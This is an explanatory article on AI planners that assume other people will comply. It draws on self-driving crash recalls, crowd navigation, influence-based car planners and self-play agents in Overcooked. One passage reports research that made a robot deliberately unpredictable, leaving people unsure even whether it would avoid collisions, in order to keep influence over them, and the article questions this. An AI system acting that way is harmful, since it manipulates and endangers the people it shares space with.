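# When AI planners treat other people's decisions as if they were under their control

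## What it means to plan as if another person's decision were your own

In artificial intelligence, planning means comparing possible courses of action by their predicted results and choosing one. A *planner* is any system that does this, such as one that steers a car, plays a board game or works out a buyer's opening offer. Very often the plan depends on a *counterpart*, a person or other agent whose own decision affects whether the plan works, such as the driver in the next lane, the seller, the patient or the manager who has to approve it. *Assumed compliance* is the error of planning as though the counterpart will certainly do what the plan requires.

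The error is much older than computers. Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century economist and moral philosopher, had a name for the politician who commits it: the "man of system". In the passage that Liberty Fund's *Adam Smith on social change and “the man of system” (1759)* reprints, this reformer imagines that he can arrange the members of a society as easily as a hand arranges chess pieces. He forgets that in society "every single piece has a principle of motion of its own". (The year in that title is the book's. The passage itself comes from Part Six, which Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, described as "altogether new" in the edition of 1790.)

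Smith's reformer makes this mistake out of vanity, but a planning program can make it just by searching for the combination of variable values with the best score. The other driver's speed is one of these variables, as is the planner's own, and unless a programmer marks the difference, the search will adjust both.

### Control, influence and prediction

A planner *controls* a quantity when it sets the value, as a car does with its own steering angle. It *influences* a quantity when its actions change the odds. Signalling early, for example, makes the driver behind more likely to leave a gap. Other things it can only *predict*, such as whether that driver is in a hurry. A planner can influence and predict another person's decision but, short of using force, cannot control it.

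*Cooperative Bayesian Optimization for Imperfect Agents* (Khoshvishkaie, Mikkola and colleagues, 2024) studies a simple case in which an AI assistant and a human user search together for the highest point of an unknown function of two variables, each setting only one coordinate. The assistant can't go to the point it likes best on its own, so it chooses its coordinate based on what it expects the user to do with the other. It models the user as someone who revises beliefs too cautiously and sometimes tries points just to explore. Planning ahead with that model helped the pair find the peak, as long as the user did not explore too much.

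Whether a planner can plan to influence a person's decision or only predict it depends on whether its model allows the decision to change in response to the planner's actions. *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy with Implicit Guidance Agent* (2021) compares agents that help a person with a shared task in which only the person can change their own target. The "supportive" agent assumes the target will stay the same whatever the agent does. The "implicit guidance" agent expects the person to watch it, guess what it is heading for, and perhaps switch targets. The task and the person are the same in both cases, and the decision remains with the person.

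Werner (2025), in *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence*, draws a related distinction between two senses of "can". In the strict sense, an agent can do something only if it has a strategy that succeeds no matter what everybody else does. In a weaker sense, which Werner calls "co-can", the agent relies on what it knows about other people's intentions. For example, Henry loves Sue and knows that she will be at a chess match at ten tomorrow, so Henry co-can meet her. But Sue does not like Henry and would stay away if she knew his plan, so he can meet her only as long as she does not know it. A planner that treats a co-can as a can assumes that other people will do what its plan requires.

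### Merging in front of another car

Suppose a car can either merge in front of another car or wait for a later gap. Merging scores 10 if the other driver yields. If the other driver doesn't yield, the cars collide and merging scores −100. Waiting scores 4 either way.

If the other driver yields with probability p, merging is worth 10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100 on average. Waiting is worth 4, so merging is better only when p exceeds 104/110, or about 94.5%. If the driver yields nine times in ten, merging is worth −1, five points less than waiting.

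A planner can easily get this wrong in two ways. *Joint optimisation* means choosing the best combination of one's own and the counterpart's actions, as if one could choose both. The planner finds that "merge, and the other yields" has the highest score and merges, without considering how likely the other is to yield. *Point prediction* takes the probabilities into account, but only to pick the counterpart's most likely action, which the planner then treats as certain. If the counterpart has a 90% chance of yielding, the planner assumes it will yield and values merging at 10, when the true value is −1.

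| Chance that the other driver yields | True value of merging | Value by point prediction | Value by joint optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −56 | −100 | 10 |
| 60% | −34 | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | −1 | 10 | 10 |
| 95% | 4.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 8.9 | 10 | 10 |

Point prediction changes its answer at 50%, when the right place is 94.5%. Everything in between is a range of drivers whom the planner will cut up with full confidence. (Learned planners can arrive at the same behaviour through conditioning on success, that is, by copying whatever actions accompanied good results in past data.)

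A forecast that allows for more than one outcome can still be too narrow. In *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026), robot planners used forecasts of pedestrians' movements that understated or overstated the uncertainty. With overconfident forecasts, plans that met the safety limits according to the forecasts routinely broke them in execution. In one scenario, the log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes (lower is better), was above 1.04 with overconfident forecasts and 0.127 with underconfident ones.

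Serious engineers use a version of joint optimisation. In *Interactive Joint Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Chen, Veer and colleagues (2023) describe an NVIDIA planner that computes paths for its own car and nearby cars together, under the constraint that none of them collide. They call unlimited control over the other cars "obviously naive", so the planner adds a penalty when its solution moves another car off the path that a separate forecasting model predicted, and a further penalty when that car has to accelerate or brake sharply.

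In the merging example, suppose the forecast has the other car holding its speed, and the planner incurs such a penalty, c, for making it yield. The planner then compares 10 − c with 4 and merges whenever c is below 6. The −100 for a collision doesn't enter that comparison, because the planner has already excluded the collision by choosing the other car's path. The penalty does discourage the planner from relying on other people, but it is not an estimate of how often they refuse.

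The design still did well in 50 simulated scenes, scoring 0.95 for avoiding collisions that were its own fault, against 0.66 for a version that only avoided the forecast paths. Chen and colleagues attribute the few remaining collisions to other cars that failed to yield while turning right or changing lanes, and argue that the simulator should not have counted these against their planner. They may be right, but the joint plan leaves out the possibility that another car won't yield. They also mention that when the forecasting model offered several possible futures, its probabilities were usually so poor that they ignored them and used the future with the lowest cost, which meant choosing the forecast that suited the plan.

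It is sometimes reasonable for a planner to assume that other people will comply. *Collaborative Behavior Models for Optimized Human-Robot Teamwork* (2019) explicitly builds this assumption into the robot's cost function, so the robot predicts that all its teammates will give the optimal collaborative response. This requires everyone to know the shared plan beforehand or be able to communicate it unambiguously as they work. A rehearsed assembly crew might meet that condition, but two strangers driving on a motorway do not.

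### Strong and optimistic plans

Researchers in automated planning already had precise terms for this in 2000, when Jensen and Veloso wrote *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains*. The paper distinguishes system agents, whose actions the planner chooses, from environment agents, whose actions can never be part of the plan. A *strong plan* reaches the goal whatever the environment does, while an *optimistic plan* requires only that some possible outcome of each step leads towards the goal.

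The algorithms work backwards from the goal. Let V be the set of states from which the plan already works, initially just the goal, and let δ(s, a) be the set of states that might follow if the planner takes action a in state s. Strong planning adds the pair (s, a) to the plan only if every state in δ(s, a) is in V, while optimistic planning requires only that at least one is. The algorithm then adds the new states to V and repeats the step until V includes the starting state. For the merging car, δ(start, merge) contains two states, merged and crashed. Only merged is the goal, so strong planning rejects the merge and optimistic planning accepts it. An intermediate version, the strong cyclic plan, may loop but never enters a dead end, which fits a driver who lets gaps go by until a safe one opens.

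Optimism is sometimes the right policy. In an example that Jensen and Veloso take from earlier work, a robot has to lift a block three levels while a baby, who is an environment agent, may hit the robot at any moment and permanently break it. No strong plan exists, so they see no reasonable strategy other than the optimistic plan, which is to keep lifting for as long as the robot works. They recommend strong planning where a strong plan exists and reaching the goal matters most. The robot loses nothing by trying, whereas the car in the example with the other driver gives up a guaranteed 4 and risks −100.

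Neither type of plan uses probabilities, so a strong planner will not merge in front of a driver who yields 999 times in a thousand, while an optimistic planner will merge even if the driver yields only once in a thousand. To do better, a planner needs some model of how the other person decides.

### Four assumptions about what the counterpart will do

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on one another, offers several such accounts. The four below appear often in work on AI planners, and each fails in a different way when the other party is an ordinary person.

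A *best response* is the action that does best given a belief about what others will do. If the planner believes the other driver has a 97% chance of yielding, merging is the best response, with an expected value of 6.7 compared with 4 for waiting. At 90%, the best response is to wait. These calculations are correct, but the planner can still choose badly if its belief is wrong. Drivers in general may yield 97% of the time, while this one is late for a shift and will not. People also learn how the planner behaves and adjust, so a belief that was accurate last month may no longer be.

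A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. Suppose the other driver scores the outcomes the same way: 10 for going through while the merging car waits, 4 for yielding, and −100 for a crash. Then "I merge, you yield" and "I wait, you go" are both equilibria. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each driver holds back with a probability of 94.5%, the same threshold as before, because only that probability makes the other driver indifferent between going and holding back. Both then hold back about 89% of the time, and they crash in about 3 encounters out of 1,000. Two strangers can't work out from the definition which of these equilibria they are in. *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023) lists this as one of two obstacles for robots that work with people, because the human has to know which equilibrium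 the robots have settled on. The other obstacle is that people may be unable to compute an equilibrium at all.

In a *Stackelberg game*, one player moves first, expecting the other to give a best response to that move. The merging car starts to move into the lane, and the other driver compares 4 for yielding with −100 for a crash, and yields. The first mover therefore values merging at 10, the same answer as joint optimisation gives. This holds only if the other driver sees the move, believes that the car will carry through with it, and cares about the result as much as the model assumes. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the driver notices and a 95% chance that a driver who notices will yield. The chance that the driver notices and yields is then 90.25%, and merging is worth about −0.7. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives driving examples that illustrate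 the first two conditions: a fast-walking pedestrian who is looking at a phone and may not know the car is there, and a driver who will make room for a car crossing several lanes only if that car commits to moving along.

*Level-k reasoning* does not assume that everyone reasons perfectly. A level-0 player does not reason about others, and each higher level chooses the best response to the level below. Suppose a level-0 driver keeps going. A level-1 merging car predicts this and waits. A level-2 merging car predicts a level-1 driver, who would yield to a car that keeps going, so it merges. A level-3 car waits again, and the choice keeps alternating at higher levels. A planner that misjudges the other driver by one level, in either direction, can therefore cause a crash. People do not all reason to the same fixed depth, so how deeply they reason in practice has to be measured.

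### The opposite error: people as obstacles

When roboticists built cautious planners that assumed no cooperation from other people, they ran into the *freezing robot problem*. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes how, once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops dead or makes pointless manoeuvres. This happens because the planner forecasts where each person might be over the next few seconds, with some margin, and in a crowd the margins together cover the whole floor.

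Better forecasts of each person's path do not solve this problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats an argument from earlier work that even a robot with perfect knowledge of everyone's path would freeze if it had no model of cooperation between itself and the people around it. In a dense crowd, the gap a walker needs often opens only when somebody sees the walker coming and shifts a little, so a planner that assumes people won't react to it can't find that gap.

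*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, by Trautman, Ma and colleagues, compared ways of planning a robot's path through a university cafeteria at lunchtime, over 488 runs. A run counted as unsafe when the robot came within a metre of a person, neither was doing anything to avoid a collision, and the operator had to stop the robot. A planner that forecast each person's movement separately was unsafe in 63% of its runs, compared with 19% for one that also modelled people and the robot making room for each other. The researchers' explanation is that the first planner didn't account for people responding to the robot, so it found no way through the crowd and crept along the walls, where it did not move precisely enough to be safe. An even more cautious planner never endangered anyone, but it stopped moving forward once the crowd was denser than 0.55 people per square metre. The operator stayed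 within a few metres of the robot and probably affected how people behaved, but that was true for every planner in the test.

Treating people as unresponsive was therefore more dangerous here, as well as slower. The cooperative planner also has a weakness. It computes a probability for every combination of paths, including the robot's, picks the most likely combination, and has the robot follow its part. Trautman and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on a single prediction of how everyone in the room will move and assumes it is correct, which it presumably is not.

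Later methods handle this trade-off differently but still face it. Worst-case planning doesn't need an accurate forecast of people's behaviour as long as its assumed limits on how they can move are correct, but *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes it as a known cause of freezing in dense crowds. A standard collision-avoidance method gives each party half the responsibility for avoiding the other, but Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *TASC*, note that real pedestrians do not reliably do their half. They trained a robot in simulation to keep moving, penalising it 50 points for running out of time, the same as for hitting someone. Across 30,000 test episodes, it ran out of time in fewer than 0.5% at every crowd size, but its collisions with pedestrians rose from 4.5% of episodes with five people in the room to 17.4% with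 ten.

A vehicle's caution also changes how pedestrians behave. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, point out that if a vehicle always yields, pedestrians soon learn to step in front of it, and the vehicle can end up going nowhere. Their alternative uses a mixed Nash equilibrium. Vehicle and pedestrian each choose between slow and fast at every step, and the chance of yielding rises as they get closer but never reaches certainty, so a small threat remains. They tested this with 27 people, who each made 20 crossings in front of a real vehicle limited to 0.2 metres per second. The pedestrians' yielding followed the predicted curve closely, but only if we assume they treated a collision as about as bad as losing 3 seconds. The vehicle's controller had computed its strategy by treating a collision as bad as losing 100 seconds. The participants knew that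 a human passenger could abort the crossing if they were in danger, and after each of three emergency stops, the pedestrian involved admitted to deliberately testing the passenger's reactions.

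## Self-driving cars that expected another driver to give way

Something close to the merging example happened in Mountain View, California, on 14 February 2016. A Google test car was driving itself along El Camino Real when it pulled out into the side of a passing bus. The car had detected the bus, and its software had predicted that the bus would yield.

### The Google car and the bus

According to Google's account, now online as Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), the company had programmed its cars a few weeks before the crash to hug the kerb before turning right, as local drivers do. The right-hand lane of El Camino is often wide enough for two lines of traffic, so a car that waits in the middle to turn right holds up everyone behind. The Google car was hugging the kerb when it had to stop for sandbags around a storm drain. It waited for a few vehicles to pass, then began to angle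 back towards the middle of the lane at about 2 mph as the bus came up from behind at 15 mph. The software predicted that the bus "would yield to us because we were ahead of it", but the bus kept going.

The test driver made the same prediction as the car. *Google Self-Driving Car Caused its First Accident* (Crowe, 2016) quotes the accident report that Google filed with the state. According to the report, the driver saw the bus in the left mirror, believed it would stop or slow down, and let the car continue. The two vehicles collided about three seconds later. The prediction wasn't absurd, since a bus at 15 mph covers about 20 metres in three seconds, which is probably enough room to stop. The collision damaged a fender, a wheel and a sensor on the car, and nobody reported an injury.

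Google accepted "some responsibility", replayed the incident and thousands of variations of it in a simulator, and refined the software to rate buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield than other traffic. This corrects the forecast, but Google did not explain how the planner uses it, which matters just as much. At 2 mph a collision scrapes a fender, so −100 is too harsh a score. If a scrape scores −20, merging beats waiting when the chance of yielding exceeds 80%. Cutting the estimate for buses from 90% to 70% would then make a planner wait if it weighs outcomes by their probability, but a planner that uses point prediction would still pull out, because yielding remains the more likely outcome.

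### Zoox and Cruise

In the 2025 Las Vegas crash, the software made the opposite forecast to the one in the Google crash. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) that the problem arose at speeds above 40 mph, when another vehicle crept out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped. The software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle would keep coming, and plan a path on that basis. By the time the prediction proved wrong, it was too late to avoid a collision.

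On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi crashed in Las Vegas. According to a company statement quoted in Fox Business' *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash*, the robotaxi predicted that another car would move forward, so it slowed and steered right, presumably to pass behind. The crash happened because the other driver stopped completely and stayed in the shoulder lane to yield to the robotaxi. Nobody was hurt.

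So the plan relied on the other driver continuing rather than giving way, and it failed when the driver stopped out of courtesy. If the forecast had included a 20% chance of stopping, that would have been a reason for the planner to search for a path that worked either way, for instance by braking earlier.

Zoox paused all its driverless vehicles after the crash. Two days later it concluded from simulations that the fault occurred only above 40 mph, and it resumed service in areas with lower speed limits. It had installed new software on every affected vehicle by 17 April and filed the recall of 270 vehicles on 1 May. In the filing, Zoox gives the cause as overconfidence but describes the remedy only as a software update that addresses the issue, so outsiders can't tell whether it made the forecast less confident, made the planner less dependent on the forecast, or both.

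Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) describes a crash on 3 June 2022, when one of the company's driverless cars was turning left across oncoming traffic. An oncoming vehicle was doing about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. The Cruise car's software predicted that the vehicle would turn right, into the car's path, and braked hard to avoid a head-on crash. Instead, the vehicle left the turning lane, went straight on and hit the Cruise car near its right rear wheel. According to the police report, the other driver was mostly at fault. Cruise suspended such left turns across its fleet, then released a software update in July that improved the predictions. It determined that the updated software would have taken a path that avoided the crash.

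This was probably not a case of assumed compliance. Cruise told NHTSA that the car had to choose between two risks and chose the one with less potential for a serious collision, as a planner that weighs outcomes should. Cruise also counted only one such crash in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. But stopping there was safe only if the other driver obeyed the lane markings, and the driver's speed of 40 mph in a 25 mph lane was already a reason to doubt that.

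### Planning around the other driver's reaction

Four months after the bus crash, *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) presented a planner that deliberately relies on other drivers' reactions. Autonomous cars traditionally predicted where other drivers would go and stayed out of their way, which made the cars defensive and hard to understand. But a driver who sees a car edging into the lane may slow down, and a planner can use that reaction.

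The first step is to estimate what human drivers want. Researchers record people driving and use inverse reinforcement learning to look for a scoring function under which the recorded driving would be close to optimal. This function, R_H, is a weighted sum of features such as speed and closeness to other cars. The self-driving car has its own scoring function, R_C.

For every path c that the car might take, the planner works out the path h that would score best for the human:

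h*(c) = the h that maximises R_H(c, h)

It then chooses the path that scores best for the car once it has taken that reaction into account:

c* = the c that maximises R_C(c, h*(c))

This planner searches only over c, and the human's path follows from what the human supposedly wants. Joint optimisation would instead search over c and h together for the highest R_C. The planner's setup is a Stackelberg game in which the car moves first.

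A simplified example shows how the car finds a good path without trying them all. Let m, between 0 and 1, be how far the car has edged into the lane, and suppose the driver behind chooses a speed v to maximise −(v − 30)² − 20mv. This driver would like to do 30 metres per second, but the penalty for speed grows as the car moves further into the lane. Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives a best response of v = 30 − 10m, so if the car is halfway in, the driver slows to 25. The planner can also calculate that each extra tenth of a lane slows the driver by another 1 metre per second, and use this to adjust its path. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) does the equivalent for whole paths, using implicit differentiation to calculate how the human's best path would shift if the car's path shifted slightly. The car replans at every time step in close to real time.

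The planner produced manoeuvres that nobody had programmed as signals. It merged in front of a human driver to slow them down, and blocked two lanes to push a driver into the third. At an intersection, it backed up slightly so that the human would go first. In a conference poster by Sadigh and colleagues, a car that treats the human as a moving obstacle instead hangs back and merges behind them.

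Sadigh argues against modeling the human as planning around the car in turn, because the full two-player game is too hard to compute and people don't follow Nash equilibria in everyday tasks anyway. The simpler model still makes a strong assumption about a stranger in the next lane. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) describes the person as computing a best response using a reward function that differs from the robot's but is known.

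If the driver in the toy version is looking at a phone, the term 20mv disappears. The driver stays at 30 however far the car edges in, but the planner keeps predicting 25. Replanning does not fix this by itself, because at the next step the planner observes that the driver hasn't slowed down, applies the same model, and again predicts that the driver is about to slow down.

Sadigh recognizes this problem in the thesis, warning that robots can easily endanger people by relying on inaccurate models learned from data, and that if the other driver seems distracted, the car's safest strategy may be not to change lanes. Sadigh also proposes that the car check whether the driver is paying attention by nudging into the lane a little and watching for a reaction.

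The merging example shows how much a nudge can help. Suppose 80% of drivers are attentive and would yield to a merge, while the other 20% are distracted and would not. With those odds, the car should wait, which earns 4 points. Suppose also that 90% of attentive drivers slow down when the car nudges, as do 10% of distracted ones, who happen to be slowing anyway. If this driver slows, the chance that they are attentive rises to 97.3%, and merging earns an average of 7 points. If not, the chance drops to about 31%, and the car waits. The driver slows 74% of the time, so nudging first earns 6.2 points on average, provided the nudge itself carries no risk. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) found that probing drivers in this way was significantly better than passive observation for estimating things like driving style and attention. But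 a nudge can itself cause a collision, even at low speed, as when the Google car hit the bus at only 2 mph.

### What people did in the simulator

Sadigh and colleagues tested the 2016 planner in a driving simulator with human participants and concluded that the car could get people to respond as intended. To test whether this still works once people are used to the car, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, had people meet a car with this type of planner 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. Ten participants drove with a steering wheel and pedals, while another 45 took part online, watching the start of each encounter and picking a response from a menu. Everyone earned points for making progress and avoiding crashes.

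At first the car got people to yield, but they did so less and less. By the last encounter, the online participants were passing the car significantly more often than at the start, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded to begin with. The ten simulator participants got significantly further along the road in all three settings. They had already practised without the autonomous car until they reached expert-level scores, so they probably improved by learning what the car would do and how to get around it, not just by getting better at the controls.

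The test was hard for the planner because its only goals were to avoid collisions and to slow the human down, which drivers have good reason to resist. An ordinary merge, which delays the other driver by a second or two, might keep working for longer. But the scoring also favoured the planner, which assumed that people wanted exactly the points on their screens, and no such score is available on a real road.

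Sagheb and colleagues responded by making the robot less predictable. They tried adding random noise to its actions, rewarding it for varying its behaviour, and rewarding it for keeping people unsure of its aims, including whether avoiding a collision was one of them. In a test with a delivery drone that crossed people's paths 25 times, unpredictability appeared to help the robot keep its influence. On a public road, a few more successful merges don't seem worth leaving other drivers unsure whether a car will try to avoid hitting them.

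People also depart from the best response for reasons other than distraction or learning. In a driving study in *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), an autonomous car planning a left turn had to predict whether an oncoming human driver would try to make the light. When the light rarely turned red, accelerating was the optimal choice, yet people preferred to stop. A model that treated drivers as roughly rational failed to predict this, but one that accounted for how people distort probabilities and rewards under risk predicted it correctly. In Las Vegas, Zoox's software also predicted that a driver would go, but the driver stopped.

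A planner can depend less on any single model of the driver by planning for several reactions at once. The planner in *Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction* (2017) considers a range of possible human responses to each possible robot action. In one example, the best plan is to wait first, because there is time to see whether the human speeds up or slows down. In another, both cars accelerate, the human is more persistent, and the robot gets cut off, but the cars do not crash.

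### Cars that never count on anyone

A planner can also err the other way and run into the freezing robot problem, which Trautman and Krause described in 2010.

On a road, the equivalent is a car at the end of a slip road in heavy traffic. In the merging example, waiting scored 4 because a later gap was sure to come. In traffic so dense that gaps open only when somebody makes room, waiting may be worth nothing, and merging is then better once the other driver's chance of yielding exceeds about 91%. If being stuck there is bad enough to score, say, −10, the threshold drops to about 82%. Trautman and Krause were right that a planner has to count on other people to some extent, or it will never get anywhere. But being stuck does not make the other driver more likely to yield, and even at −10 the car should wait if three drivers in ten would refuse.

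A planner also needs less cooperation in a sparse crowd, where the robot can usually find a gap without anyone making room for it. The navigation method in *Frozone* (2020) reduces freezing without assuming that people will cooperate, but it is meant for crowds of up to about one person per square metre.

### Learning from the merges that worked

All of the planners above explicitly model the other driver, whether accurately or not. A planner that learns from recorded drives may have no such model, and it can learn to act as if other drivers will give way without anyone having programmed it to.

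Suppose an engineer trains a model on 1,000 recorded runs of the merging example to predict the car's action from the situation and the final score. In 500 runs the car waited and scored 4. In the other 500 it merged, and the other driver yielded 60% of the time, so 300 runs scored 10 and 200 ended in a crash and scored −100. To drive the car, the engineer gives the model the current situation and a desired score, and the car takes the action the model predicts. If the desired score is 10, the car will merge even though merging scores −34 on average, because every recorded run that scored 10 included a merge.

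The model has learned the probability that the car merged given a score of 10, which is 1. The planner should have used the probability of scoring 10 given a merge, which is 0.6. If only one merge in the 500 had succeeded, the first probability would still be 1. With the target set to 10, conditioning on success in this way leads to the same choice as joint optimisation, however rarely other drivers yield.

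Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, examined two methods from 2021 with this weakness. Decision Transformer works like the model above, and people usually asked it for the highest score in the data. Trajectory Transformer predicts whole sequences of actions and consequences and searches them for a high-scoring one, so it can end up choosing the other driver's behaviour along with its own.

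The simplest test has a car following another along a straight road for ten seconds. Half the time the leading car speeds up and keeps going, and the other half it brakes hard at the last possible moment to stop just before the 70-metre mark. The following car can't predict which will happen. It earns points for distance and loses 100 for a crash. The training data came from controllers of varying aggressiveness, some of which crashed.

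| Method | Average score | Runs without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, asked for the highest score in the data | 28.5 | 50% |
| Decision Transformer, asked for the best controller's average score | 68.9 | 100% |
| Decision Transformer, target tuned by hand | 73.4 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, default search | 58.8 | 100% |
| Trajectory Transformer, more aggressive search | 67.3 | 91.7% |
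| Villaflor and colleagues' method | 78.5 | 100% |

When given the highest score as its target, Decision Transformer crashed every time the leading car braked. A lower target prevented the crashes but reduced its score in runs where the road was clear. Tuning the target by hand worked fairly well, but Villaflor and colleagues found the best value quite arbitrary and expected it to be very hard to find in a more complex setting. Their own method scored almost as high as the best controller in the data, which scored 78.6.

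That method trains two separate models, one for what the car might do and one for how its surroundings might respond. It generates every combination of the two, at most 256, and picks the option whose worst predicted outcome is best. For the merging car, the worst outcome is −100 if it merges and 4 if it waits, so it waits. However, the method covers at most 16 responses from the surroundings, and if the other driver's refusal to give way is so rare that the model never generates it, the car will merge. The car's caution therefore depends on which responses the model has learned to generate, and nobody directly sets how rare a refusal must be before the car ignores it.

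The evidence is less clear in more realistic driving. In a simulated town that the models had not trained on, the new method completed 96.3% of routes. Decision Transformer completed 92.0% with the highest target and 96.0% with a tuned one, and Trajectory Transformer completed 89.0%. But Implicit Q-Learning, which estimates the value of actions cautiously instead of being given a score to aim for, reached 99.0%. On a harder set of routes with lane changes, Decision Transformer with the highest target had 1.7 collisions per kilometre and the new method had 1.9, but results varied so much between training runs that the difference means little. The straight-road test proves that the bias exists and can be severe, but the later tests don't show that it was the main problem in fuller traffic.

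Two other papers from 2022 still ask the model for a result but change how that result is defined. *You Can't Count on Luck*, by Paster, McIlraith and Ba, groups together runs that differ only by chance and relabels each run with its group's average score. In the merging example, all 500 merges get the label −34, whether or not the other driver yielded, and all 500 waits get 4. The car now waits when asked for the best available label. If drivers yielded 97% of the time, merges would get 6.7 and the car would merge, as it should. In tests that included the number puzzle 2048 and Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, the model's scores came much closer to the requested scores than with ordinary conditioning.

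In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues condition the model on a learned summary of the future, trained to leave out information about chance events. The summary can record that the car merged, but not that the other driver happened to yield. This method did significantly better than Decision Transformer in highly random environments.

The model can still learn how the car's actions influence other drivers after the labels are averaged to remove luck. Suppose drivers yield to 97% of merges that the car signals early and to 60% of abrupt ones. The average label is then 6.7 for the signalled merges and −34 for the abrupt ones, so the model learns to signal. These averages come from past encounters, so they can't show how drivers will behave once they are used to the new car. Sagheb's participants changed their behaviour within 36 encounters.

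### Driving software in 2025 and 2026

The 2016 planner computed one reaction from one driver, using a short list of features. More recent systems learn their forecasts from large amounts of recorded driving and predict many road users at once. Some, such as NVIDIA's 2023 joint planner, also plan the car's own path in the same step. In late 2025, Waymo described its system as a single large model that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car, with a separate layer to check those paths. In principle, forecasts in these newer systems can depend on what the car is about to do, as Sadigh wanted, and can include several possible reactions.

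Zoox's recall after the Las Vegas crash shows that a modern system can still put too much confidence in a prediction about another driver. A later Zoox recall involved a different kind of reliance on other drivers. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (December 2025), the company reported that its vehicles had sometimes crossed the lane line unnecessarily at or near intersections, and could stop in front of oncoming traffic. It warned that an oncoming road user might not notice or react. Zoox had updated all its vehicles on public roads by 19 December.

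## Game-playing agents trained on copies of themselves, in Overcooked and Diplomacy

A self-driving car's planner usually learns to predict other drivers from records of human driving. Many game-playing programs learn without such records, through *self-play*, in which an agent trains by playing with copies of itself. Self-play has produced programs that play chess, Go and poker better than any human. But a copy always does what the agent would have done in its place, so the agent never learns what happens when a partner does something else.

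Suppose two players walk towards each other in a corridor. They score 1 if they pass each other, by both keeping left or both keeping right, and 0 if they block each other. An agent that trains with its copy will settle on one side, say left. A second training run, with different random starting values, may settle on right. The two agents then score 0 together, although each scores 1 with its own copy. If half of all runs settle on each side, agents from different runs average 0.5. Researchers call a test between separately trained agents *cross-play*, and they use the drop from the self-play score to the cross-play score to measure how far an agent relies on partners like itself.

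*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal of self-play as finding the strategies π₁ and π₂ with the highest J(π₁, π₂), where J is the average score when one player follows π₁ and the other follows π₂. This joint optimisation is legitimate during training, because the programmer controls both players. It becomes assumed compliance when the finished agent plays with a person, because π₁ was chosen to work with π₂ and the person doesn't know π₂.

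### Why self-play is safe in chess but not in a shared kitchen

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, whatever one player gains the other loses. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that sound self-play methods for these games converge to a minimax strategy, the one that does best against an opponent's strongest reply. An agent that wrongly believes its opponent is perfect may miss chances to exploit a weak one, but it still does at least as well as it expected. In a balanced game, it will therefore not lose on average, whoever it plays.

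*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two tiny games to show what happens when an agent expects others to play well and they make a mistake. In the competitive game, the agent picks the branch where it expects 3 points, but gets 7 because its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent picks the branch that leads to 8 points if its partner also chooses well, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1 point, the worst result available.

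A third player also removes the guarantee, even if the players are dividing a fixed total. One opponent's mistake can benefit the other opponent, and two opponents can gang up on the agent. In practice, self-play has still worked very well in six-player poker, where players have little use for each other's help. It has more trouble when an agent needs other players' cooperation to do well.

### Self-play agents in Overcooked

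Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it for 20 shared points. Their version has five kitchens, including one where the cooks easily bump into each other and one where a wall separates them, so neither can make soup alone.

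The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen, split the recordings in two, and trained one imitation model on each half. An agent designed to work with people practiced with the first model, and the second took the place of a human in the tests.

Self-play agents did very well with their own copies but scored far less with the simulated human, and struggled even to match an agent that imitated people. The simulated human's weaknesses can't explain the whole drop, because an agent trained with that exact simulated human scored far higher with it.

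In two of the kitchens, Carroll and colleagues also tested a planner that worked out the best joint plan for both cooks, took the first step, watched what its partner did, and planned again. It outscored the self-play agents when paired with itself, but its score, like theirs, fell sharply with the simulated human. Much of the loss seems to have come from expecting the partner to move optimally, when people play much more slowly. The planner replanned at every step without revising its assumptions about the partner, like the car that keeps predicting a distracted driver is about to slow down.

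Another planner did use a human model, but relied on a single prediction of what its partner would do. It played well when it had an exact model of its partner. With the model from the other half of the recordings, it often got stuck in a loop with its partner until the end of the game.

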